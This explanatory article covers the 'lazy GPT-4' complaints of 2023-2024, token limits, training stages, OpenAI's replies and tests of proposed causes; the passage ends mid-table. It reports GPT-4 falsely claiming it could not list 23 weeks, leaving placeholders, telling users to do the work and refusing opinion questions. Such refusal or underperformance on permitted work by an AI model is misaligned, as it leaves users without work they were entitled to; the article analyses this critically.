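# The "lazy GPT-4" complaints of 2023–2024 and how user pressure pushed AI models to finish whole tasks

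## Background: GPT-4 Turbo, how a chat model is updated, and what selection means

The "lazy GPT-4" complaints were user reports, mostly from late 2023, that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo did only part of the work people gave it. Some users asked for a program and got an outline with comments in place of code. Others asked for an edited file and got a fragment and advice to fill in the rest themselves. OpenAI, which also makes the chatbot ChatGPT, acknowledged the complaints in December 2023. In January 2024 it released an update meant to reduce the problem, which it also called "laziness". Similar disputes over other models continued into 2026.

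Users called the behaviour "laziness". Here the word means that a model delivers only part of a task it can do, or tells the user to do the rest, and it implies nothing about motive. The episode also bears on whether user dissatisfaction works as a kind of selection that favours models that finish whole tasks.

### GPT-4 Turbo and its output limit

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023 at its first developer conference, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI DevDay* (2023). It became the model behind ChatGPT, according to *Generative AI as Development Platform*, and developers could call it from their own software through OpenAI's API (application programming interface) under the name gpt-4-1106-preview. OpenAI charged developers $0.01 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.03 per 1,000 output tokens, compared with $0.03 and $0.06 for the standard GPT-4.

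A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes. As a rough guide, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* equates one token with about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and found that the number of characters per token differed between them by some 20 to 50% on prose and code.

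GPT-4 Turbo had a context window, the amount of text it could take into account at once, of 128,000 tokens, or more than 300 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo* page and Microsoft's *gpt-4* catalogue entry both list its output limit, the most it could write in one reply, as 4,096 tokens, which is about 3,000 words. Some developers learned of the output limit from an error message. In the forum thread *Gpt-4-1106-preview Context Length?*, one of them set the maximum reply to 6,000 tokens, "a reasonable amount" given the size of the context window, and the API rejected the request.

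The number of lines of code that fit in 4,096 tokens depends mostly on their length. Google's *Long context* guide equates a million tokens with 50,000 lines of 80 characters, or 20 tokens a line, so 4,096 tokens hold about 205 such lines. Few programs fill every line, though. In *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026), a set of 20,602 short Python programs averages 174.6 tokens and 27.2 lines, or 6.4 tokens a line, so about 640 lines fit. A larger codebase in Google's *Problem solving across 100,633 lines of code* (2024) came to 816,511 tokens, or roughly 8 a line, so about 505 lines fit.

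None of these counts used GPT-4's own tokenizer, but a developer in the forum thread *Rules of Thumb for number of source code characters to tokens* measured Python at 4.2 characters per OpenAI token. The short Python programs average 27.5 characters a line, so at that rate 4,096 tokens would hold about 625 lines, close to the estimate of 640.

If a user asks the model to rewrite all of a 1,000-line file, the new file needs about 8,000 tokens at 8 tokens a line, nearly twice the output limit. Even at 6.4 tokens a line, it needs 6,400. The model can read the whole file, since the context window holds about 16,000 such lines, but it cannot return the whole file in one reply. It can stop partway, spread the file over several replies, or abbreviate. A comment such as "rest of the file unchanged" is then not laziness in the sense used here, because the full text could not fit in that reply.

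### What can change a reply

A chat model's behaviour starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. That text includes tutorials and forum answers full of lines like "your code here", so some incomplete answers may come from this stage. In *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models for very long texts. Some refused, including a base model, which has had pretraining and little else. The researchers concluded that safety training was not the only source of the refusals.

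The developer next fine-tunes the model on example answers, which teaches it to respond to requests instead of just continuing a text. If the examples abbreviate long code, the model learns to abbreviate. The next stage is preference training, usually called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). People compare replies, and the developer often trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments. Further training then makes the chat model more likely to produce replies that score well. The result depends on what the raters notice. A rater who skims a reply without running the code may well prefer a tidy outline to 200 correct lines.

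All three stages change the weights, and a changed set of weights is a new version of the model. OpenAI calls a fixed, dated version a snapshot. It offers snapshots so that developers can keep using one version whose "performance and behavior remain consistent". Outsiders cannot inspect the weights, so they rely on OpenAI's word that a snapshot stays the same.

The remaining influences act after training. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a product places before the user's message. OpenAI writes the one for ChatGPT, while developers who use the API write their own. The system prompt can greatly affect the length of a response. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, for a 1,000-word analysis and got 326 words. When they added a system instruction to be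 as detailed and lengthy as possible, they got 988. They also raised the randomness setting, so the instruction may not account for the whole increase. On another prompt, which asked for a list of challenges in AI alignment, the "detailed" version was slightly shorter than the plain one.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, applies the model's edits to files and controls when the model runs again. If the harness sends the model only part of a file, the model will edit only that part, however thorough it is.

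Finally, a chat model's replies usually involve random sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. With GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI introduced a "seed" setting that makes replies repeatable "most of the time".

Sampling alone can make a model seem lazy. Suppose a model leaves out the body of one function in ten. If the omissions are independent, it would complete a request for one function 90% of the time, but a request for ten functions only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Two people using the same snapshot on the same day could reasonably disagree about whether it is lazy, and a single bad reply is very weak evidence that the model has changed.

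A company can therefore change the system prompt, the harness, the sampling settings and the maximum reply length without releasing a new snapshot. OpenAI also lets developers set how verbose its more recent models are and how much they reason before answering. It offers no minimum length setting, so a developer who wants a longer reply has to ask for it in the prompt. So ChatGPT can behave differently even when the model has not changed. Tests through the API are better evidence about the model than impressions from ChatGPT, because a developer can remove most of the ambiguity by calling a named snapshot with a fixed system prompt and fixed settings.

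### What users called lazy

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that reads a file of orders and returns the total each customer spent, leaving out refunded orders. A complete answer might be:

```python
import csv

def totals_by_customer(path):
    totals = {}
    with open(path, newline="") as f:
        for row in csv.DictReader(f):
            if row["status"] == "refunded":
                continue
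            name = row["customer"]
            totals[name] = totals.get(name, 0) + float(row["amount"])
    return totals
```

A lazy answer to the same request:

```python
import csv

def totals_by_customer(path):
    totals = {}
    with open(path, newline="") as f:
        for row in csv.DictReader(f):
            # add logic here to skip refunds and sum the amounts
            pass
    return totals
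```

The lazy version has the right name and structure and runs, but it returns an empty result for every file. The complete version takes about 80 tokens, or 2% of the output limit, so length doesn't explain the missing code.

The comment in the second version is a placeholder, the form of laziness that programmers complained about most. GPT-4 produced placeholders before the Turbo model existed. *Towards Autonomous Hypothesis Verification via Language Models with Minimal Guidance* (2023) reproduces code that GPT-4 wrote in September 2023. One line held an empty list with the comment "Replace with your general prompts", and a function that should have queried a language model returned the words "Placeholder response". The researchers suspected that the placeholders came from the model's training, or from many such examples in its training data.

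Users also complained of partial lists, where a model gives some of the items and stops. In one simple case, Ma and Liu asked for a list of eight alignment challenges and counted five in the response.

Refusals are different because the reply states that the model cannot or will not do the task. A refusal counts as laziness only if the model could have done the task, which is not always easy to establish. Zhang and colleagues group false claims of inability with early stopping as "lazy strategies". When asked for 8,192 words, the 26 models they tested used these strategies in more than 10% of replies on average. GPT-4 Turbo could not write 8,192 words in one reply, so its refusal would have been accurate.

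Finally, a model may tell users to do the job themselves. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a conversation in which a user asked for an algebraic calculation and received a Python script to run. This is lazy if the model has a tool for running code and could have finished the work itself. Without such a tool, a script may be the most reliable answer it can give.

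Incomplete answers are common among the failures people report, whatever the cause. In *Should I Give Up Now?* (2024), they made up 40% of the failures with GPT-4 and GPT-4o and 25% of those with the later GPT-5.1. These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often ordinary requests get incomplete answers.

A reply cut off by the output limit is different from a lazy reply, which usually ends normally, often with a friendly closing line. Within weeks of the launch, Prokopp (2023) found that long replies from gpt-4-1106-preview broke off in the middle of a sentence or even a word, and never exceeded 4,096 tokens.

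The API labels each reply with a finish reason, which gives developers a more reliable sign of why the reply ended than its appearance does. According to docs.rs' *Enum FinishReason*, "length" means that the reply ran into a token limit, and "stop" means that the API returned the model's complete output, though "complete" means only that the model ended the reply itself. In the forum thread *Chat Completions output cutting off without hitting max_tokens limit*, a developer asked for ten examples and sometimes got five and a half, labelled "stop". The prompt was 2,286 tokens long and the total sometimes stayed under 3,000, so the model sometimes stopped after about 700 tokens or fewer.

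The limit probably explains only a minority of the complaints about code. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) counts 60,451 Python snippets that models wrote in chatbot conversations, with an average length of 26 lines, or perhaps 200 tokens. But that average may understate how much code users wanted, because a model that skips code also writes short snippets. People with long files were the most likely to run into both the limit and skipped code.

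### What selection requires

Selection is a process in which variants differ (variation), some are kept or copied more than others because of that difference (differential retention), and the difference is passed on to later variants (carry-over).

A gardener who saves bean seed shows all three. Suppose the pods in the plot average 12 cm, and the gardener keeps seed only from plants whose pods average 15 cm. If 40% of that 3 cm advantage is heritable, next year's pods will average 12 + 0.4 × 3 = 13.2 cm. The change depends on all three conditions. If the plants were identical, the gardener would have nothing to choose between. If the gardener picked seed at random, the choice would not favour any length. And if the long pods were due to a sunny corner of the plot rather than the seed, next year's crop would average 12 cm again.

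Selection requires competing variants. If the company tries five system prompts on ChatGPT users and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints, that is selection, even though the model's weights never change. An engineer who reads the complaints and adds "write out all the code" to the system prompt has made a repair, because there were no variants to choose between.

A commercial model would show variation if its candidate versions finished the same tasks at different rates, over enough repeated runs to rule out sampling noise. Such differences are plausible. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* quotes posts in which OpenAI explained that separate training runs, even on the same data, can produce models that differ noticeably in personality, writing style and refusals. OpenAI did not mention differences in how often the models finish tasks, and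 outsiders rarely see the candidates a company rejects.

Differential retention is harder to show. OpenAI said that before a release it runs offline evaluations and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions, and then decides whether the new model is an improvement for real users. This shows that the company chooses among versions. Crediting the complaints also requires evidence that completeness affected the choice, such as a release test that measures skipped code or a candidate that OpenAI dropped because it skipped too much. If OpenAI chose a more complete model for its price or speed, users would be just as satisfied, but their complaints would not be the reason it was chosen.

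Showing carry-over requires a series of snapshots, tested on the same tasks with the same system prompt and settings, in which the gain persists. It also requires a link between one version and the next, such as reused training data, a reused reward model or a test that every later candidate has to pass. Complaints do not automatically provide that link. In its launch post for GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI promised never to train on data that developers send through the API, so a failed request there could not become a training example by itself. The snapshots are also going out of service. OpenAI now lists the January 2024 version, gpt-4-0125-preview, as deprecated, so later researchers increasingly depend on the tests people ran at the time.

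## July to December 2023: the complaints and OpenAI's first replies

### The summer dispute over GPT-4

People called GPT-4 lazy months before GPT-4 Turbo existed. The Daily Dot's *Dawg it won't listen* traces the question "Is GPT-4 becoming lazy? Or is it me?" to a Reddit post of June 2023. In July, Business Insider reported that the model had become "lazier and dumber" after a "radical redesign". According to VentureBeat, one paying subscriber compared the change in GPT-4 to a sous-chef becoming a dishwasher, and users of OpenAI's developer forum had been describing weaker reasoning and poorer answers.

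Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, denied that the company had made GPT-4 dumber. He said each new version was smarter than the last, and guessed that people who use a model more heavily start to notice faults they had missed. He also asked for examples of tasks where it had got worse.

Outsiders could check whether GPT-4 had changed, because OpenAI offered both its March and June 2023 versions through its API. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to both versions, and to the March and June versions of the older GPT-3.5. For the coding test, they took the 50 newest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and asked for the code only. They submitted each reply unedited to LeetCode's automatic judge and called it "directly executable" if the judge accepted it, which meant that it was valid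 Python and passed the site's tests. The share of GPT-4's replies that were directly executable fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

The June version had started putting three backticks and the word "python" above its code and three more backticks below. Chat windows use these marks to display code in a box, but they are a syntax error in Python, so the judge rejected programs that would otherwise have worked. In a later version of the study, the researchers removed the non-code text from the replies and tested them again.

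| Version | Accepted as written | Accepted after removing non-code text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 2% | 48% |

So GPT-4 solved 26 of the 50 problems in March and 35 in June. With so few problems, some of that gain may be luck, but there is no sign that its coding ability declined. The researchers still counted the marks as a fault, with some reason, because they had asked for code only and software that runs the replies automatically would have failed. But the fault wasn't laziness, since a program that passes its tests rarely has a placeholder where the logic should be, and GPT-4's June replies were about 20% longer than its March ones.

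Another result in the study looks more like laziness. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to reason step by step. Its average reply shrank from 821 characters in March to fewer than 4 in June, about the length of "No", and its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, explained most of that fall. All 500 numbers in the test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". A model that always answers "prime" gets full marks on an all-prime test, so the apparent collapse was a switch from one default guess to another.

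They confirmed that the June version skipped the reasoning, but the March version had done little reasoning either. In one reply it listed the primes it should try dividing 19,997 by, did none of the divisions, and declared the number prime, which it is. The extra 800 or so characters contained hardly any of the work the user had asked for. Reply length is therefore a poor measure of how much of a task a model has done.

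Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished more generally between a model's capabilities and its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities mostly in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. If a model starts giving worse answers to the same prompt, its behaviour has changed, but it may still have the capability and show it when prompted differently. They accepted that this would not comfort people whose prompts had stopped working or developers whose products had broken.

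A complaint of laziness is always a complaint about behaviour, so evidence that GPT-4 had kept its abilities would not refute it.

The models' behaviour had certainly changed between March and June. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's response rate on 1,506 opinion questions dropped from 97.6% to 22.1%. In the June example they print, GPT-4 declined to answer on the grounds that it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its opinions differed between the two versions. When they asked the same version of GPT-3.5 twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so random sampling explains only a small part of the change.

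Some of the other swings also involved format. GPT-4 followed an instruction to answer yes or no inside square brackets 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, when it still used the brackets but capitalised the first letter. With software that looked up facts on Wikipedia, its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version had not kept to the format the software required. James Zou, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse. OpenAI said on 20 July that most of its metrics had improved, but conceded that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

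The software developer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined at all. He thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were seeing more of the flaws, which is close to Welinder's guess. To test a memory of better answers in April, someone would need to run the April prompts again, several times, on both versions. Willison also complained that OpenAI changed its models without release notes, so developers had to discover the changes themselves.

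The Decoder reported that OpenAI responded to the summer's criticism by keeping the March version of GPT-4 available until at least summer 2024. That extended access to an existing model but did not by itself change the next one.

### November: a new model and a wave of complaints

GPT-4 Turbo was available in ChatGPT from its launch on 6 November, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces GPT-4 Turbo, assistants, and new API features*. OpenAI later said it had last updated the model on 11 November, but didn't say what had changed. Since API snapshots are supposed to stay fixed, the update probably applied to the version in ChatGPT.

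In mid-November, OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its paid service, because a surge in sign-ups had exceeded its capacity. Its board then dismissed and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The press began covering the complaints about laziness in the last week of the month.

One of the clearest complaints came from Matthew Wensing, a startup founder who asked ChatGPT to list every week between 27 November 2023 and 5 May 2024. The Daily Dot reported that ChatGPT answered that there were 24 weeks, said it could not produce an exhaustive list, and recommended a date calculator. There are 23 weeks if both dates count, and listing them would take perhaps 200 tokens of the 4,096-token output limit. When Wensing showed the model how the list should look, it wrote the list, which shows that it could do the task it had just declined.

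Wensing also wanted about 50 lines of code. *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that ChatGPT wrote a few examples and offered them as a template for the rest. At 8 tokens a line, the full answer would have needed about 400 tokens, so the output limit doesn't explain this case either.

Digital Trends' *Here's why people are saying GPT-4 is getting 'lazy'* reproduced a list of GPT-4 failures that Rohit Krishnan had posted on X on 28 November. GPT-4 had replied that a file was too long to convert and that it could not read a link or a Python file, and it had written only the first three lines of a table. Krishnan blamed safety training for making it "lazy and incompetent". The table is a good example of laziness. The other items are harder to classify without the full conversations, because the file may really have been too long, and whether ChatGPT can open a link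 or a file depends partly on the software around the model.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, came closest to a controlled comparison. On the same day, Mollick repeated a sequence of data analyses from July with Code Interpreter, the ChatGPT tool that runs Python. Mollick wrote that GPT-4 still knew what to do but "keeps telling me to do the work", and what had been one step now took many. This partly answers Willison, because Mollick repeated old requests instead of relying on memories of old answers. But it was a single user's informal test, which Mollick called anecdotal. OpenAI could also have changed the model, the system prompt and the tool between July and November, and the test can't show which was responsible.

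Programmers complained mostly about placeholders. Nick Dobos, an app developer, asked ChatGPT to write the game Pong in SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for building app interfaces. ChatGPT kept inserting placeholders and "todo" comments even after Dobos told it to leave them out. Dobos suspected that the model was trying to fit everything into one message, and would have preferred a reply that stopped partway, with a button to continue it. Another programmer had gone back to writing code by hand for a week and a half.

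Will DePue, a researcher at OpenAI, was already asking on X for examples. Matsakis reported on 1 December that two OpenAI employees had publicly attributed at least some of the problems to a known software bug. OpenAI did not answer Matsakis's questions. Like Narayanan and Kapoor in the summer, Matsakis distinguished capability from behaviour, and noted that rewording a request sometimes got the work done.

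A programmer on Reddit defended the November version, arguing that it followed instructions exceptionally well but had little direction without them. The programmer advised people to build custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own standing instructions. Another user had built about six with very detailed instructions, which the user said ChatGPT still regularly ignored.

### What the complaints can show

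In the longer discussions on OpenAI's forum, people called many different problems laziness. The opening post of *Why I Think GPT Is Now Lazy* suggested that replies had stopped at about 850 tokens since the November conference, and that the model left placeholders to stay within that length. That would be about a fifth of the official output limit, or about 100 lines of code at 8 tokens a line. The poster gave no measurements and described the explanation that followed as "entirely speculation".

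Several people in the thread described clear cases of laziness. One asked for "full and complete code" and still found parts missing. Another needed to implement repetitive byte operations from a video standard and got the whole output only after telling the model that typing would hurt their hands. A third estimated that work that once took one or two exchanges now took 10 to 20.

Other complaints in the same thread had little to do with unfinished work. An API user with an application for legal text found gpt-4-1106-preview wordier and more repetitive than GPT-4, and said it often stopped mid-sentence, which is more typical of a reply that hits a token limit. Someone else couldn't get ChatGPT to read uploaded files of one or two kilobytes. A subscriber in Germany objected to a limit of 40 messages in three days, and another participant explained that "three days" was a mistranslation of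 "three hours".

The mix of ChatGPT and API complaints is a serious problem because ChatGPT users, unlike developers who called a named snapshot, rarely knew when OpenAI had changed something. If both groups say that "GPT-4" has got lazy, they may be describing one fault in the weights or several unrelated faults. Even an API name identifies a model reliably only if it refers to a fixed version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues called ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, which the provider can point at updated versions. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

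The complaints were also self-selected, because people had more reason to post about an answer with placeholders than about a complete program. Once "lazy" became the common word, people could apply it to almost any disappointing answer. The complaints also spread to Google reviews, where Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Investigates ‘Lazy’ GPT-4 Complaints On Google Reviews, X* found a one-star review of OpenAI over GPT-4's decline.

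OpenAI also did not publish how many people used GPT-4, so the complaints could not be compared with a total. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to LatestLY, but that includes people on the free version, which ran GPT-3.5, so the number using GPT-4 was smaller. If 1 in 10,000 of the 100 million got a lazy reply in a given week, that would be 10,000 people, easily enough to produce everything the press quoted. A rate of 1 in 10 would look much the same from outside. A growing number of complaints can't show that the rate was rising, because the number of subscribers was growing too.

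The complaints show that GPT-4 in ChatGPT sometimes left out short, easy work that it could do. Wensing's two requests alone are good evidence of that. The complaints also make it fairly likely that something had changed during the autumn, since experienced users described the same few patterns within weeks of a new model's release and Mollick saw one of them on repeated requests. They don't show how common the behaviour was or how much it had increased. Measuring that would require running a fixed set of tasks and counting the omissions, which the developer of the coding tool Aider attempted in December.

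### OpenAI's posts of December 2023

OpenAI (2023) replied through the ChatGPT account on X at 4:24 UTC on 8 December (the evening of 7 December in the United States). It said it had heard the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier", but "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional". It added that model behaviour could be unpredictable and that the company was looking into a fix.

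This answer was more sympathetic than Welinder's in July, but it committed the company to very little. OpenAI did not say that it had measured a decline. Griffin (2023), in *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy*, noted that OpenAI did not indicate whether the complaints had convinced it, although its promise to look into a fix suggests that it thought something might be wrong. OpenAI's claim that the behaviour was unintentional rules out a plan to make GPT-4 lazy, but not a side effect of some other deliberate choice, such as training the model to be brief. The statement also covered only the model, so it would still be true if OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's system prompt or harness after 11 November. OpenAI did not mention the bug that its employees had described a week earlier.

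The reply puzzled many readers, since it was unclear how the model could have become lazier if nobody had changed it for almost four weeks. *OpenAI is Aware of ChatGPT's Laziness*, by Ghosh, reports that one user pointed out that a model is just a file, and that OpenAI responded directly. Search Engine Roundtable quotes the response as saying that "the idea is not that the model has somehow changed itself since Nov 11th". OpenAI explained that differences in model behaviour can be subtle, that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded", and that customers and employees may take a long time to notice and fix such patterns.

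On this account, any decline came with the model that OpenAI had released by 11 November, and people recognised it later. This fits the dates, since Wensing, Krishnan and Mollick posted 16 or 17 days after the update, long enough for regular users to run into the same problem repeatedly and compare notes. By writing "may", OpenAI left open whether any prompts had got worse, and it did not say which prompts it had in mind. Still, this account would explain why some people found GPT-4 nearly unusable while others saw nothing wrong. If the fault affected long or repetitive coding requests, someone who mostly asked for recipes would not encounter it.

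In further posts, OpenAI described how chat models are made. The Decoder quotes it as calling the work an "artisanal, multi-person effort" rather than a "clean industrial process". OpenAI also said in these posts that separate training runs can produce noticeably different models, even in "evaluation performance" and "political bias". *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (Nagpaul, 2024) attributes this remark to Altman. The Decoder and Search Engine Journal attribute the posts to OpenAI, and Search Engine Journal names the ChatGPT account.

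OpenAI suggested, as a general point, that models can end up different without anyone intending it, but it did not say that an unlucky training run had made GPT-4 lazy.

If OpenAI followed its usual release procedure in November, with the A/B tests it described in a post of 9 December, then the version people called lazy passed those tests. This is quite possible without carelessness by OpenAI. Suppose a new model raises satisfaction by 2 points on 95% of requests and lowers it by 20 points on the other 5%. The average still rises by 0.9 points (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20), so the new model would pass a test based only on the average. But people whose requests mostly fall in that 5% would be much worse off.

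Complaints can reveal what such an average hides, and OpenAI seems to have seen them that way. It asked users to "keep the feedback coming" because this helped with what it called a "dynamic evaluation problem". It did not say how a complaint would enter a release test or a training set, or whether completeness would count in choosing the next version.

OpenAI had said only that there were no updates after 11 November, which leaves both the launch of GPT-4 Turbo and the 11 November update itself as possible causes. Griffin reported OpenAI as saying that no changes to the model explained its behaviour, from which readers could easily conclude that GPT-4 had deteriorated on its own or for lack of updates. A model's weights stay the same until someone changes them, but the same weights can produce different replies if the input changes. One user who answered OpenAI's first post wondered whether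 a model that knows the date might imitate people who get less done in winter.

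## December 2023: proposed causes and the tests of them

OpenAI never published a cause for the laziness. Users and researchers proposed several and tested a few, mostly by measuring the length of replies.

### The winter-break hypothesis

One guess became known as the winter-break hypothesis. If people get less done in December, the text they write then may be less detailed, and a model trained on it might write less when its system prompt contains a December date. The idea is easy to test because a developer can change only the date.

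Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal-data company UniCourt, ran that test on GPT-4 Turbo through the API. In a post that Willison reproduced, Lynch says he sent the same request every time, asking the model to complete code for a machine-learning task without using libraries. The system prompt gave a date in either May or December. Over 477 replies for each month, the mean length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of about 5%. A t-test gave a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷, which means that if the date made no difference, a gap at least that large would come up less than once in four million tries.

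Lynch gave no units for the reply lengths. Saleem, in *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy*, reported them as tokens, but a mean of 4,298 tokens is impossible for a model that can write at most 4,096. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* gives the unit as characters and the cost of a run as about $28. That cost supports characters as the unit. At 4.2 characters per token, the 954 replies would have cost about $29, compared with about $120 if the lengths were in tokens. The gap in length was therefore about 50 tokens, or eight short lines of code.

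Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, disputed the result. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that he considered the t-test invalid because reply lengths do not follow a normal distribution, and that he found no significant difference with a more suitable test. Ximalaya describes what is probably the same attempt, with 80 replies for each month and a p-value of about 0.089, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

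Skewed data can mislead because a few very long replies can raise the mean. Suppose 95 of 100 May replies have 4,000 characters and the other five have 8,000, while all 100 December replies have 4,000. The May mean is 200 characters higher, which is almost the gap Lynch found, even though 95 of the May replies are the same length as the December ones. The usual alternative to a t-test is a rank test, which sorts all the replies by length and checks whether one month's replies tend to rank higher. But skew matters most in small samples. With 477 replies a month, a t-test is fairly reliable unless the skew is extreme, so calling it "invalid" is probably too strong.

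The failed replication is also weak evidence against Lynch's result. Lynch's p-value implies that the lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. With that much variation and only 80 replies for each month, a t-test would detect a real gap of 212 characters only about 56% of the time.

Checking the p-value repeatedly as replies come in, and stopping once it falls below 0.05, can also produce a false result. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%, and with ten it rises to about 19%. Lynch didn't say whether 477 was the planned number, but repeated checks are very unlikely to produce a p-value as small as Lynch's. Matei Zaharia, who worked on the summer study of GPT-4's changes, told CIO Dive that the difference was small and "could well just be due to chance". A small difference can still be real, though, and 954 replies are enough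 to detect one.

The more serious problem is that Lynch compared only two months. Small changes in wording can alter a model's output for reasons unrelated to meaning. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) found that adding a space at the start or end of a prompt changed more than 500 of 11,000 answers from GPT-3.5. Swapping "May" for "December" could have a similar effect. A better test would use all twelve months and several tasks. If March and April also differed by 200 characters, the season would not explain the difference between May and December.

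Even if Lynch's gap was seasonal, it was too small to explain the complaints. If the lengths were roughly normal, a random May reply would be longer than a random December reply about 59% of the time, which few users would notice. A 5% cut also can't explain why ChatGPT declined to list 23 weeks. The complaints also began before December. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* mentions refusals after Thanksgiving, which fell on 23 November, and users had already called GPT-4 lazy in June.

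### Tips and emotional appeals

Some users tried to get complete answers by claiming a disability or promising ChatGPT a tip. If such prompts work, the model can do more than it does by default, though the lack of a tip is unlikely to be why it does less.

The programmer Theia Vogel tested how offering ChatGPT a tip affected its replies on 1 December 2023. According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses*, Vogel asked for the code for a simple convnet, a type of neural network often used on images, in the programming library PyTorch. Vogel then added a sentence either refusing to tip or offering $20 or $200 "for a perfect solution". Mauran reports in *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'* that Vogel repeated the experiment five times. Replies were 11% longer than the baseline with the $200 offer, 6% longer with the $20 offer, and 2%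 shorter with the refusal.

Five replies is a very small sample. If Vogel's replies varied as much as Lynch's, with a standard deviation of 15% of the mean, the difference between two averages of five would have a standard error of about 9%, so an 11% gain could easily be noise. The results came out in the expected order, but three random numbers would fall in that order one time in six.

Vogel attributed the extra length to more detail in the answers. But a model can make a reply 11% longer by adding a fuller introduction, more comments or a list of possible improvements, without filling in any placeholders. A reply can also become shorter and more complete if one line of working code replaces a paragraph telling the user how to write it. Testing whether tips reduce laziness would require counting the missing parts, as the developer of Aider did for emotional appeals later that month.

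Vogel had expected pretraining to produce some effect, because internet forum posts that offer money probably get longer answers, but was surprised that RLHF had not removed it.

Vogel's post prompted Salinas and Morstatter to include tips in their study, which they ran from 1 December to 3 January. They used 11 kinds of question with short answers, such as whether a film review was positive. GPT-3.5 was right 78.6% of the time with no mention of tips, 78.0% when the prompt said there would be no tip, and between 78.1% and 78.3% when it offered tips of $1 to $1,000. Meta's smallest Llama 2 model improved from 41.8% to 52.6% with a $10 offer, but the largest fell from 65.0% to 56.9% with $1,000. These results don't measure completeness, since one-word answers can hardly be left incomplete, and the study didn't include GPT-4 Turbo.

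Later work on newer models has also found little benefit from offering money. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight short tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or decoding letters. Average accuracy was 68.1% when the prompt ruled out payment and 68.6% when it promised $0.50 per correct answer. They concluded that models always exert maximum effort, because the prompt does not alter the underlying computation. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that writes half a program runs fewer steps of computation than one that writes all of it, and the prompt can affect where it stops.

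In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put short sentences before a wide range of tasks for five models, including GPT-4o. Promising a $1,000 reward had mixed effects, but when the sentence called the task meaningless or the effort futile, replies became shorter and a model acting as judge rated them worse.

Direct requests for good work also have an effect. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) gave seven models four kinds of writing task, and other models compared the results without knowing which prompt had produced them. When the prompt stressed the importance of performing well, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. When it offered to fund an outcome the model had ranked high in earlier choices, instead of one it had ranked low, the judges preferred the result 51.2% of the time, which is about chance.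 The appeals for effort also lengthened essays by an average of 17 words and incident reports by 66. The judges tended to favour longer texts, so length may account for part of the gain.

So the evidence supports asking for thorough work more strongly than offering money. The results also suggest that these models can often write better replies than they do by default, which makes training a plausible cause.

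### Short examples in training

*LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that the examples used in fine-tuning can limit how much a model writes. The researchers asked eight models for texts of up to 30,000 words, and each wrote at most around 2,000. That is about 2,700 tokens, so even GPT-4 Turbo's output limit would have allowed more.

To test the cause, researchers fine-tuned the same base model, GLM-4-9B, on three versions of a set of 180,000 chat examples. Each version left out replies above a different length limit.

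| Longest example allowed | Share of examples kept | Longest output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
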